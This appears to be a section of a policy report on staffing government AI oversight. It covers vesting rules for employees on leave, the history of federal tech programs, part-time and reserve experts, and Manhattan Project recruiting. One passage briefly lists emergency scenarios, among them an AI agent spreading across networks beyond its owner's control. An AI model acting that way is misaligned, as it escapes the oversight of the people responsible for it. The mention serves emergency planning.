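An employee who takes leave from a company to work for the government, instead of resigning, might keep her unvested shares. Until 2026 it was unclear whether this was legal. Another criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 209, forbids outside pay for government work, and shares that vest during the leave could look like outside pay.

On March 3 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), which concludes that a company does not generally break the law by letting an employee's stock vest while she is on leave to work for the government. The office's advice binds executive agencies but not the courts. OPM had asked about a hypothetical Tech Force recruit from a large, publicly traded technology company. The company awards her restricted stock units in December 2024, before anyone has discussed government service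 with her. They vest every three months over three years on the sole condition that she remains employed. In January 2026 she takes 12 months of unpaid leave to join an agency.

The question was whether there was "an intentional, direct link" between the shares and her government service. The lawyers weighed six factors:

- the company's dealings with the agency
- the employee's power to influence the agency on the company's behalf
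- the company's stated purpose
- other evidence of its motive
- whether people outside government get the same benefit
- whether payment depends on government service

They concluded that the shares were a reward for past work and a reason to return to the company. The company's only new decision was to grant leave, and the shares vested automatically as a result.

A company that wants to lend people this way should make any discretionary share awards before it decides whom to nominate, because a special award shortly before or after a nomination would look like payment for government work. New awards during the leave could also break the law. Employees on leave for government work must not get better benefits than those on leave for comparable jobs elsewhere. The lawyers thought options that vest purely with time were much the same as RSUs, but they declined to decide about start-ups, where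 shares often replace salary.

Continued vesting during leave could be worth far more to a researcher than any federal pay rise under discussion. In the earlier example, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic after one year lost shares worth $14.1 million. If the company instead gave her a year's leave and continued the vesting, about 56,600 shares worth $4.7 million would vest while she worked for the government, and the rest would stay on schedule. She would lose only the difference in salary, about $247,000. The opinion permits this arrangement but does not require it, so a company could still refuse leave or stop the vesting.

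OPM expects to use the DOJ opinion mainly for the 100 or more managers it is recruiting for Tech Force, a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). By early June, the program had taken on its first person directly from a partner company. OPM Director Scott Kupor also plans to combine leave with the $400,000 salaries for investment specialists.

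Ethics lawyers object that a person on leave has divided loyalties. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked whether such staff would steer government decisions to benefit their private employer. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, was most worried about section 208. He said giving advice on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in that administration.

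Kupor replies in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) that pay an employee earned in earlier years is not payment for government work if it vests on its original terms. Nearly everyone the program wants from the private sector has pay of this kind, and he thinks making them forfeit it would be unworkable. He also argues that the government already cuts itself off from most of the country's talent, since under 2% of the workforce has a federal job.

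This is a good answer on section 209, but it does not address Painter's point. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that recruits would recuse themselves from anything that affected their companies. That is plausible for the hypothetical recruit, a GS-14 who works on separate technology projects and makes no policy. It is much less plausible for an OpenAI researcher who comes to CAISI to test frontier models. She would remain an OpenAI employee, so the company's financial interests would count as hers under section 208 even if she owned no shares. If CAISI assigned her only to Google's models, she would be judging her employer's competitor. Leave could work well for people who defend government networks or build government software, but it would not remove most of the conflict of interest for people who oversee AI companies, even though it solves the pay problem.

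### The proposed authority for AI experts

Salvador and colleagues proposed that Congress create a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" program, modeled on the Pentagon's. Agency heads or their chief AI officers could each hire up to 20 AI experts with the same freedom from hiring rules and the same flexibility over pay.

The biggest change would be for civilian agencies. The Commerce Department, for example, could pick a particular researcher for CAISI without advertising the post or ranking other applicants. Twenty experts would nearly meet the lower estimate of 25 overseers, though they would make little difference to a state laboratory. If Congress copied the Pentagon's pay limits, an expert could earn about $290,000, which is above the $195,200 limit on the main scale but less than critical position pay already allows.

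The proposal would not change section 208, the conflict-of-interest law. The same brief also suggests a part-time reserve of technologists who would keep their company jobs, but the law would apply to them too.

Agencies could already get much of what the proposal offers by appointing researchers through direct hire and setting their salaries through critical position pay. This would take more paperwork for each person. Only 25 people were on critical pay in 2025, which suggests that few agencies thought it worth the effort under the old rules.

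## Fixed-term technology programs from the US Digital Service to Tech Force

Since 2012 the US government has run a series of programs that hire technologists for fixed terms, called tours of duty, that usually last one to four years. Most recruits then return to industry. In a typical program, a central team finds and tests applicants, and agencies assign those hired to particular projects. Recruits can work in government without giving up a private career, and agencies get skills their permanent staff lack.

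The programs have attracted plenty of applicants, and some have done measurably good work. But they mostly hired software engineers, designers and data scientists to improve public services, and there is no evidence that they have drawn people who train frontier models.

### The programs before 2025

The Obama administration started the Presidential Innovation Fellows program in 2012 to place senior technologists in agencies as advisers for about a year. In 2014 some of the fellows helped set up 18F, a software consultancy inside the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. Other agencies paid 18F to build software or help them buy it. The fees were supposed to cover its costs, but GSA's inspector general found in 2016 that 18F had lost about $32 million.

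The US Digital Service also began in 2014, after a small team, many of them from technology companies, repaired HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013. The White House wanted a permanent team for such problems. The Pentagon set up its own version, the Defense Digital Service, in 2015. The next year it paid outside hackers to look for security flaws in the department's public websites, and they found 138 valid ones.

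The Biden administration created the US Digital Corps in 2021, whose early-career fellows serve two years and can then move into permanent government jobs. Fellows earn far less than researchers at AI companies. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA's Technology Transformation Services Violated Hiring Rules and Overpaid Incentives* (2025) cites one who received $82,597 in the first year and $85,571 in the second, including a recruitment bonus.

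The 2024 sizes in the table below are from *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to President Joe Biden by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force.

| Program | Started | Size | Pay | Term | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 2012 | 55 planned for 2024 | Up to the GS-15 limit | About one year | Current size unclear |
| 18F | 2014 | Roughly 90 at the end | Up to the GS-15 limit | Up to four years | Closed in March 2025 |
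| US Digital Service | 2014 | Over 200 in 2024 | Up to the GS-15 limit | Usually two years, at most four | Became the US DOGE Service in 2025 |
| Defense Digital Service | 2015 | A few dozen | Up to the GS-15 limit | Usually two years | Nearly all staff resigned in 2025 |
| US Digital Corps | 2021 | 71 graduates in 2026 | About $85,000 with bonus | Two years, then a permanent job | Still running |
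| AI Talent Surge | 2023 | About 250 hires in a year | Varied | Varied | Order revoked in January 2025 |
| Tech Force | 2025 | About 500 in November 2026 | About $130,000 to $195,000 | Two years | Still hiring |

The best measured result comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. After the pandemic, states had to recheck who was eligible, and many people lost coverage because of paperwork. The US Digital Service and the federal Medicaid agency helped four states automate the checks. Researchers estimated that this raised automated renewals by 21.6 percentage points and cut procedural denials by 8.3 points compared with other states, according to MeriTalk. These effects are large, though the sample is small and the Medicaid agency deserves some of the credit.

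Most of the evidence on whether people stay in government comes from the Digital Corps. Kuang (2026), who directs the program, reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 71 fellows finished in the summer of 2026 and that 87% of them, about 62 people, were continuing in full-time government jobs. The figure is impressive, but it counts people on the day they finished, not a year or two later. The Corps also offers a permanent job at the end, which helps retention. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the other programs.

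The AI Talent Surge was the first of these efforts to focus on AI. In October 2023 Biden ordered agencies to recruit AI specialists through the existing programs and ordinary hiring. The US Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with AI-related skills. By the end of March 2024 it had hired one person for AI-related work under the surge, and it planned to hire seven more by the end of August. The surge brought in about 250 people in its first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The official definition of "AI-enabling" jobs included lawyers, product managers and recruiters, so the surge probably brought in far fewer AI researchers than that.

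The task force also surveyed 161 federal employees in 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI. A frontier researcher who joined an agency without these resources could have done little with her skills.

### The 2025 cuts

In January 2025 President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The next month 21 staff members resigned together because they did not want to use their skills to carry out the cuts. GSA closed 18F in March, and nearly all the remaining staff of the Defense Digital Service resigned that spring.

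Agencies also lost ordinary technical staff. The administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, according to Government Executive (2026).

The effect on AI work is best documented at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit published in March by GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI between January and May 2025, about 10% of the unit. Some retired or resigned, and the IRS put others on long-term leave. It dismissed others because they were still on probation, the initial period of a federal job, when employees have little protection. They included AI experts with significant education and experience.

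The IRS later rehired some of these people, but others had already found new jobs. A separate AI team under the agency's chief technology officer lost half its staff, and he paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. The IRS agreed with GAO that it should identify the skills it lacked and plan how to replace them, but a hiring freeze prevented it from using its direct hire authority for data scientists.

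DOGE dismissed more than 24,000 probationary employees at 18 agencies in its first two months, according to court documents cited in UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965*. Such cuts fall first on the newest recruits, so a government AI program that had spent a year persuading researchers to leave their companies could lose them in a few weeks.

Replacing people takes much longer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, lost roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff. In September 2026 about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for security clearances, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences*. In November the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months.

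### Tech Force

OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025 to rebuild some of this capacity. OPM director Scott Kupor wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative*. Most recruits are early in their careers. OPM tests applicants and gives agencies shared lists of those who pass. Agencies hire from these lists and pay the recruits.

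The program has been much slower than Kupor planned. In December he expected to begin making offers within 30 to 45 days (Fox Business, *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*). By mid-April OPM had sent agencies more than 700 vetted candidates, but Kupor was not sure anyone had started work (FedScoop, *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*). In May about 200 people had been through the hiring process and about 10 were at work (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*).

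Tech Force had about 60 people at work in June and about 500 in mid-November, half its original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). At that rate, roughly 90 more people a month, it would reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year late.

Officials mostly blamed delays on the steps after an agency has picked someone. Kupor said it took time for human resources staff to turn a manager's choice into an offer. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said her human resources office might take a month to bring new people on board, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. The housing department overhauled its hiring process first and was only reaching background checks in May. In June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*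 to look for other causes of delay, including unavailable interview panels, unconfirmed funding and slow security paperwork.

Pete Waterman, who directs the government's cloud security program, said in a social media post that veterans' preference was making it harder to recruit tech workers, according to Nextgov's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026). He was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post.

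The Institute for Law & AI had expected some of these problems. It warned that agencies might struggle to find money for the recruits because Congress had provided no dedicated funding, and that a similar program had failed to place many of its candidates. That program, the Presidential Management Fellows, was for early-career staff of all kinds. OPM selected the finalists and left the hiring to agencies. In the ten years before the program ended in 2025, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. Slow hiring was one likely reason, and agencies also had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired.

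Tech Force had White House support, a fast hiring authority and lists of tested candidates, but it still took about five months for its first ten hires to start work. A researcher who needed access to highly classified information would probably wait longer.

OPM has since added branches for particular agencies. NASA Force began in March 2026, and Tech Force's director wants it to include exchanges in which NASA staff spend time in companies. Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* that the Pentagon launched War Force in June. The program seeks top engineers, and the Pentagon announced it alongside a new team working on long-range targeting and strikes, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. Kupor plans more such branches, and an AI branch would be an obvious candidate.

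### Would it work for frontier AI researchers?

Tech Force's shared lists would help a government AI program. If CAISI, the Energy Department and the Pentagon all wanted people to test models, one expert panel could assess the candidates for all three, so each agency wouldn't have to find its own experts. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, a former White House budget official called this kind of pooled hiring exactly the right tool for the government.

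Pay is a bigger problem, and the earlier programs offer little reassurance. GSA's inspector general reviewed 64 cases in which the division that housed the Digital Corps and the Innovation Fellows had offered recruits extra starting pay. More than 70% of these recruits earned more than they had in the private sector. In four examples from the report, people who had been earning between $100,000 and $140,153 received government offers of between $157,428 and $183,500. People who received extra pay may not be typical, but the examples suggest that some well-regarded recruits got a raise when they joined. A researcher with a company salary of $500,000 would take a cut of at least 60% at Tech Force rates, not counting any shares.

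The inspector general also found that the division had broken the rules for direct hire by ranking applicants to find the strongest. Under OPM's rules, an agency using this authority must consider applications in the order they arrive. The head of the GSA service that includes the division disputed the auditors' method. The auditors' reading of the rules would be a serious obstacle for a laboratory, because the difference between a competent scientist and an excellent one is very large in frontier research. An agency could require experience with large training runs as a minimum qualification, but it would then need someone able to verify that experience.

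Tech Force may reach people from frontier laboratories through the managers it borrows from companies, who can keep their unvested shares while on leave. By June, 37 companies had signed up as partners, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. Anthropic was not among them. OPM had not named the company that supplied the first borrowed manager, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. The Institute for Law & AI thought the program was mainly about modernizing old computer systems, and that adding work on testing AI models might attract better candidates.

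Supporters of the model believe that many technologists would serve if the government made it easier. Jennifer Anastasoff says roughly 11,000 have expressed interest through the Tech Talent Project, which she runs to help governments recruit technologists. She suggests that agencies ask whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young people in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first group and 3,000 applicants for its third, MeriTalk reported. These numbers are encouraging for jobs like those in Tech Force, but they are weak evidence that the government could recruit the few hundred people whom every AI company is trying to hire.

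Short terms are also more valuable in AI than in most fields, because frontier methods change so quickly that an overseer who has just left a company may be more useful than one who left five years ago. Zimmer said that she might need a person with a particular skill for only a year or two before her department's needs changed. Kupor argues more broadly in OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* that the government has wrongly asked young people to choose between a lifetime in the civil service and a permanent career in industry, when a mixture benefits both.

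Fixed terms require constant recruiting. A program with 50 overseers on two-year terms would need to replace 25 every year. If 87% stayed for a second term, the same share that took permanent jobs after the Digital Corps, it would need only about 13. But the Digital Corps recruits people at the start of their careers, and frontier researchers would have much better offers from companies. A state laboratory of 500 researchers on two-year terms would need 250 new ones every year, from a field of a few thousand people worldwide. Two years is also a short time to build a model from scratch, and each departing researcher would take away knowledge of how it worked.

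A change of president can shorten the terms further. The order behind the AI Talent Surge lasted 15 months, so anyone who joined under it for a two-year term was still serving that term when Trump revoked it. A researcher who started a two-year term in the middle of 2027 would see a new president take office before it ended. The events of 2025 may make such researchers cautious about joining. Elizabeth Linos, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks that large cuts and unstable jobs may deter young people from working for the government, according to UA.News.

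The government could fairly easily make the end of a term less abrupt. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the president let people who complete Tech Force take permanent civil-service jobs within three years without competing for them. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) described a House bill with a similar aim. Either change would help an engineer who wanted to stay at the Treasury, but it would help a frontier researcher less because the permanent job would come with the same pay limits and restrictions on owning shares in AI companies.

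## Part-time and seconded experts from the dollar-a-year men to Detachment 201

A government can also use experts without fully employing them. Some work part-time and keep their company jobs. Others come on secondment, working for the government while another organization still employs them. Either way they give up little or no company pay, so the pay gap matters much less. But they serve two employers at once, and the other employer may be selling to the government or competing with firms that do.

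### The dollar-a-year men

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, merchants, manufacturers and bankers took executive posts in federal departments for one dollar a year plus expenses, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dollar-a-Year Man*. The dollar was a formality, because US law generally forbids agencies to accept unpaid work. The practice returned in the Second World War, and companies kept paying the salaries of the executives they lent. Canada did much the same, and its government covered living expenses, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Dollar-a-Year Man*.

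Many dollar-a-year men in Washington worked for the War Production Board, which directed industry's war effort, or for its predecessor, the Office of Production Management (unrelated to today's OPM). *War Production in 1944* counts the board's dollar-a-year men together with its unpaid staff, giving 934 in January 1943, a peak of 982 that April and 533 in December 1944. Together they always made up between 4% and 5% of the board's employees, so even this agency relied mainly on salaried staff.

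The dollar-a-year men had influence out of proportion to their numbers. In January 1942 a Senate committee under Harry Truman reported on their conduct at the Office of Production Management. Glotzer (1942) quoted the findings at length in *The Truman and Vinson Reports*, published in a Trotskyist magazine. Glotzer was hostile to big business, but the quoted passages are the committee's own.

The committee found that all important procurement contracts needed these men's approval, so the whole defense program had to suit the large companies they came from. They naturally believed that only companies like their own could do the work, and that there was no time to consider smaller ones. They did not think large companies should have to subcontract profitable work or convert their existing factories to defense production. They also did not think producers of strategic materials should have to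 add capacity that might be surplus after the war, even at the government's expense.

The committee's conclusion did not depend on anyone's corruption. It wrote that the men "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions which they formerly reached as managers". The press complained that the report named nobody, but the committee was describing a bias shared by the whole group.

The committee wanted the government to pay the dollar-a-year men itself and make them cut their financial ties to their companies. Donald Nelson, whom President Franklin Roosevelt had just put in charge of war production, refused. He said he could not recruit such people on government salaries of about $10,000 a year, roughly $200,000 in today's money and close to the top of the main federal pay scale now. On January 28 he told the committee that it was frightening off businessmen the war effort badly needed,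 according to a photograph caption at the Truman Library (1942). Time magazine described the men as taking a symbolic dollar from the government while still drawing thousands from industry.

Nelson kept his dollar-a-year men. He was probably right that many would have left, though nobody tested it. The committee's remedy also had a weakness, since a government salary would not have changed any opinions the men had formed as managers. An AI researcher who sold all her shares might still believe that her old company's safety tests were good enough. Some of that belief would be bias and some would be the expertise the government wanted, and it would be hard to tell them apart.

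### The Korean War rules

The Korean War revived the practice. President Truman's *Executive Order 10182* of November 21, 1950 (Truman Library) again let agencies employ people without pay while their companies supported them, but under much tighter conditions.

Agencies had to use full-time salaried staff as far as possible and keep unpaid appointees to advisory posts. An agency could give an unpaid appointee a post with more authority only if the job required outstanding experience that it could not get from a salaried person. For every unpaid appointee, the head of the agency had to certify in writing that no qualified person was available on a full-time salary. The agency also had to file the appointee's name, post and private employer for public inspection. At least once every three months, the chairman of the Civil Service Commission had to review the appointments and report to the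 president.

The order exempted appointees from several conflict-of-interest laws, but they still could not negotiate or sign government contracts with their own employer or any firm in which they had an interest, or act on such a firm's requests for government relief. For two years after leaving, they could not pursue claims against the government on matters they had been responsible for.

These rules worked well against an executive steering a contract to his own firm, but they did less to address the Truman Committee's main worry, because a steel executive could still advise on policy for the whole steel industry. The preference for advisory posts helped, since a salaried official would at least make the final decision.

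### What the law allows now

Federal law still gives agencies several ways to borrow staff, but the most generous one, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, excludes AI companies. It covers state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The person stays on the home institution's payroll, and the agency can cover some or all of the cost, so the pay can exceed the usual federal limits.

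The act excludes for-profit companies, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Building AI Surge Capacity*. CAISI could therefore use it to borrow a professor who studies AI safety but not an engineer who worked on Anthropic's latest training run. The institute suggests that Congress extend the act to companies that employ AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence. This would in effect revive the dollar-a-year arrangement, though the government might pay part of the expert's salary.

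Agencies can appoint people from companies as experts or consultants for temporary or occasional work, but consultants may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. At CAISI, whose staff test models, a consultant could probably advise on the design of a new test, but the agency's lawyers might object if she spent six months running standard tests.

Special government employees are consultants or other short-term officials whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. The ban on outside pay for government work does not cover them, so a company can keep paying their salary and vesting their shares. Elon Musk had this status in 2025, when he worked on DOGE's cost cutting and kept his role at his companies. But the main conflict-of-interest law still applies, so a special government employee from OpenAI could not normally take part in a decision that would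 affect OpenAI's finances.

### Detachment 201

In 2025 the Army also brought in company executives part-time by making them reserve officers. Their Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, is named after the code a web server returns when it has created something. Its first four members joined as lieutenant colonels on June 13, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data company with large military contracts; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and former chief research officer of OpenAI.

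None of them had served in the military. The Army planned about two weeks of training for them, some of it online. A part-time officer of their rank earns roughly $10,000 a year, and Sankar promised to give his pay to a soldiers' charity. The pay hardly mattered to any of them. That is an advantage of this approach, but it is also one reason critics wondered what the executives would get out of it.

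The Army commissioned three more tech executives on June 10, 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Dane Knecht is chief technology officer of Cloudflare, which runs and protects internet traffic. Sam Pullara is chief technology officer of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures. Serkan Piantino co-founded Facebook's AI research laboratory and was later a vice president at Reddit.

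The Army says the first group gave "strategic counsel" on the data behind its munitions supply chain, investment in its own arsenals and factories, autonomous systems, and drone defense. Its press release gave no details, but the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, gave a few in an early 2026 interview recounted in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). He said the officers had helped the Army send software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, find ways to make critical munitions faster, and adapt self-driving car technology to aerial and maritime robots. These projects sound useful, but there is no public evidence of how much the executives contributed. Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* found that their daily duties were still unclear.

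At first, an Army spokesman said only that the officers would not make acquisition decisions. In June 2026 another spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop that they must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task before the officers do it. Howard also said the law bars them from choosing vendors.

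These rules can keep an officer from working on the subject he knows best. Miller said that Sankar, a leading AI executive, could not work on any AI program as a reservist, though he had been very helpful on how the Army manages talent. The restriction is sensible because his company, Palantir, sells AI software to the Army.

Critics think the rules are not enough. On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the first four appointments, MeriTalk reported. The fund noted that Palantir and its subsidiaries had won more than $1 billion in Pentagon contracts, and that Meta and OpenAI also had military agreements. It warned that the officers might use their positions or nonpublic information to benefit their companies, and compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". Defense analysts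 and officials in the Pentagon and Congress anonymously raised similar concerns, although some were excited about the idea itself. The criticism continued when the second group joined, according to Stan (2026) in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*.

Army spokesman Dave Butler replied that there was "plenty of precedent", and that the only difference was that the Army used to do this in wartime and now did it beforehand, according to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*. Asked why the executives could not simply advise as civilians, Miller said that they had wanted to serve in uniform and could be deployed, and that units respond differently to someone in uniform.

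The dollar-a-year precedent helps the critics as much as it helps the Army, because the Truman Committee complained about this kind of arrangement. Detachment 201 is much safer in one respect, since its seven members only advise, while the dollar-a-year men approved contracts. But recusal does not stop a member from shaping what the Army thinks it needs long before there is a contract. The 1950 rules also required regular outside review. The Army could answer much of the criticism by publishing each officer's tasks and recusals.

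Detachment 201 is weak evidence about whether frontier AI researchers would serve part-time. McGrew, who ran research at OpenAI, is the closest to a frontier researcher in the group. The others are mostly senior managers, which is why the Army wanted them.

### Other Army and Navy commissions

The Army is also recruiting technologists at lower ranks. Direct commission places skilled civilians straight into the officer corps. Usually fewer than 50 people a year join this way, most of them doctors, lawyers or chaplains. According to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*, the Army now wants people with about three to five years' experience in fields such as AI, robotics and networks to serve as lieutenants and captains in operational units.

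These officers take a shortened introductory course, which includes land navigation and marksmanship, and then complete the full training for their specialty. That makes sense for someone who will run a brigade's networks, but it would be a poor use of several months of a frontier researcher's time. Joining now takes about six months instead of 18, because a single command handles screening, waivers and tracking. Many candidates needed medical waivers or had legal problems to resolve. Six months is still about as long as ordinary expedited federal hiring.

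In June 2026, the Navy began offering Navy Reserve commissions to commercial technologists who would keep their private-sector jobs (Jamison, 2026, *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts*). The new Navy Innovation Unit combines 15 existing reservists who work for leading Silicon Valley organizations with 10 outside recruits, mostly founders and chief executives, who join as lieutenant commanders or commanders.

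*Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) reported that about 300 people applied for the 10 outside places after the Navy advertised on social media. Ben Kohlmann, the Navy's assistant secretary for manpower, said that the Navy could not compete on money and relied on the importance of its problems to attract people. Thirty applicants per place is a good response and suggests that people in the technology industry will serve if they can keep their jobs. The figure does not show how many applicants could design or train a frontier model.

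The 15 existing reservists may be the more useful precedent. They already had commissions and military training, so the Navy only had to find out where they worked. Other agencies could check whether any reservists work at frontier laboratories before starting a new recruitment program.

### Proposals for an AI reserve corps

Military reserves give a government people it can call on quickly without paying them all year. The part-time reserve proposed by the America First Policy Institute would do the same for AI, and *Building AI Surge Capacity* has a more developed plan for national security emergencies. It considers emergencies such as the theft of a frontier model, an AI agent that spreads across networks beyond its owner's control, and a hidden flaw that lets an attacker trigger failures in the AI running a power grid or similar system.

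Under the Institute for Law & AI's plan, the government would vet and clear a corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance. They would train together regularly and serve as special government employees when called up. They would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, could run the corps.

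The argument for using a reserve in rare emergencies is strong. Hundreds of permanent specialists at market rates would be very expensive and have little to do between crises, and their knowledge would go out of date. Reservists who work at the frontier stay current at no cost to the government. Preparing them in advance also avoids months of hiring, when a crisis may be over in days. If 200 reservists trained for ten days a year, the government would pay for 2,000 days of work, equivalent to about eight full-time staff.

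In a crisis, the companies would need the same people as the government. If an AI agent were attacking networks, Anthropic and OpenAI would want their best security staff working on their own systems. The institute acknowledges that organizations may resist lending experts when a crisis makes them most valuable. Job protection would stop a company from dismissing a reservist for serving, but it would not make the company willing to let its most important people join.

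Conflicts of interest would also be awkward. If thieves stole the weights of a Google model, Google's own researchers would know the most about it, but they would already be working on the problem for Google. Reservists from OpenAI could help, but they would see a competitor's security weaknesses and perhaps its methods. The government could prepare waivers and confidentiality agreements, or rely on academics and nonprofit staff for the most sensitive tasks. Both would be much easier to arrange before an emergency than during one.

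A reserve would probably work best for skills that do not depend on one company's secrets, such as tracing an intrusion, testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or judging how quickly a stolen model could be put to use. The government could get some of this expertise through contracts instead. The institute proposes identifying existing contractors with relevant expertise, writing crisis clauses into future contracts, and keeping outside experts on retainer. These arrangements would be simpler to set up than a corps, though the government would have less control over who came.

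### Limits on what part-timers could do for a state AI program

Part-timers could do much of the reviewing a state program would need. METR's review of Anthropic's research progress took about 11 weeks, or roughly 55 working days, so someone limited to 130 days a year could in principle take part in two such reviews. Part-timers could also advise on which tests to run or whether a contractor's plan was realistic. They could interview candidates for permanent jobs too, which would help an agency with nobody able to judge the candidates.

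Part-time experts could not easily replace the 25 to 50 full-time overseers that a contract-based program might need. The government would need 50 to 100 of them, working 130 days each, to cover the same hours, and most would have to stay out of decisions about their own employer. It would still need permanent staff to follow each contractor from week to week, remember what it said last time and act on the findings, though part-timers could advise them.

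Part-time work suits model development much less, because the people who understand a training run have to be available whenever it fails. A state laboratory that needed 500 full-time staff would need about 1,000 at half time, and only a few thousand people worldwide have recent frontier experience. The half-time staff would also spend the rest of their working time at companies building competing models. OpenAI would be unlikely to let its pretraining researchers take its methods to another laboratory every week, and the government would be just as reluctant to let them take its methods back to OpenAI.

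## How the Manhattan Project recruited and kept its scientists

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is probably the best-known example of a government gathering the leading experts in a new technology. The Army took it over in 1942 and ran it through the Manhattan District, under General Leslie Groves. Industrial companies built and operated plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, to make uranium and plutonium. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory worked out how to produce plutonium, and a new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons.

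The project's contractors employed about 120,000 workers at the peak, according to the Manhattan District's personnel history. Most were builders and plant operators. The Los Alamos laboratory, the closest match to a state AI laboratory, had 2,231 staff in May 1945.

### Oppenheimer's recruits

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist at the University of California, took charge of bomb design in June 1942. He first recruited groups that were already doing experiments under his direction at California, Minnesota, Wisconsin, Stanford and Purdue, and they moved to Los Alamos with their equipment, according to *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). A group from Princeton went to Harvard, learned to run its cyclotron (a particle accelerator), took it apart and shipped it to New Mexico. Recruiting whole teams let the laboratory start work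 much sooner than hiring people one by one would have.

Other war projects had already taken most of the country's physicists. James Conant, who chaired the government's National Defense Research Committee, helped persuade some project leaders to release people. Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher came from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Edward Teller came from Chicago.

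Secrecy limited what Oppenheimer could put in writing. On February 25, 1943, Groves and Conant sent him a letter that he could show to candidates. They described the bomb only as "an instrument of war" called Projectile S-1-T, but said that the president had given the project the highest priority. Several senior candidates, including Bethe and Teller, already knew about the bomb because they had met in Berkeley the previous summer to discuss its theory. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that many scientists had disliked the idea of disappearing into the desert under near-military rule, but that almost everyone realized the work might decide the war.

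Los Alamos found it harder to recruit junior scientists than senior ones. It needed many of them, and security rules prevented it from sending recruiters to universities. From November 1943, Samuel Arnold, a dean at Brown University, helped with recruiting from outside. The laboratory needed only a few senior scientists, and its staff usually knew them already. Many of these senior scientists were eager to come. A state AI laboratory, by contrast, would probably have the most trouble recruiting the forty or so people at the top.

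### The plan to put scientists in uniform

Groves wanted the scientists to become Army officers, and Oppenheimer was ready to become a lieutenant colonel. Bacher and Isidor Rabi, another senior physicist at the MIT radar laboratory, objected. They thought military discipline would damage the research, because scientists had to be free to contradict their superiors. They could point to their own laboratory, which was doing urgent military work under civilian control. Early in February 1943 Oppenheimer warned Conant that the MIT physicists would not come on the Army's terms, and that others who had already agreed might change their minds.

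Under the compromise in the letter of February 25, the laboratory would be strictly civilian while it did research. Once it began dangerous work with explosives, no earlier than January 1, 1944, officers would make up the scientific staff. No civilian from the first period would have to accept a commission.

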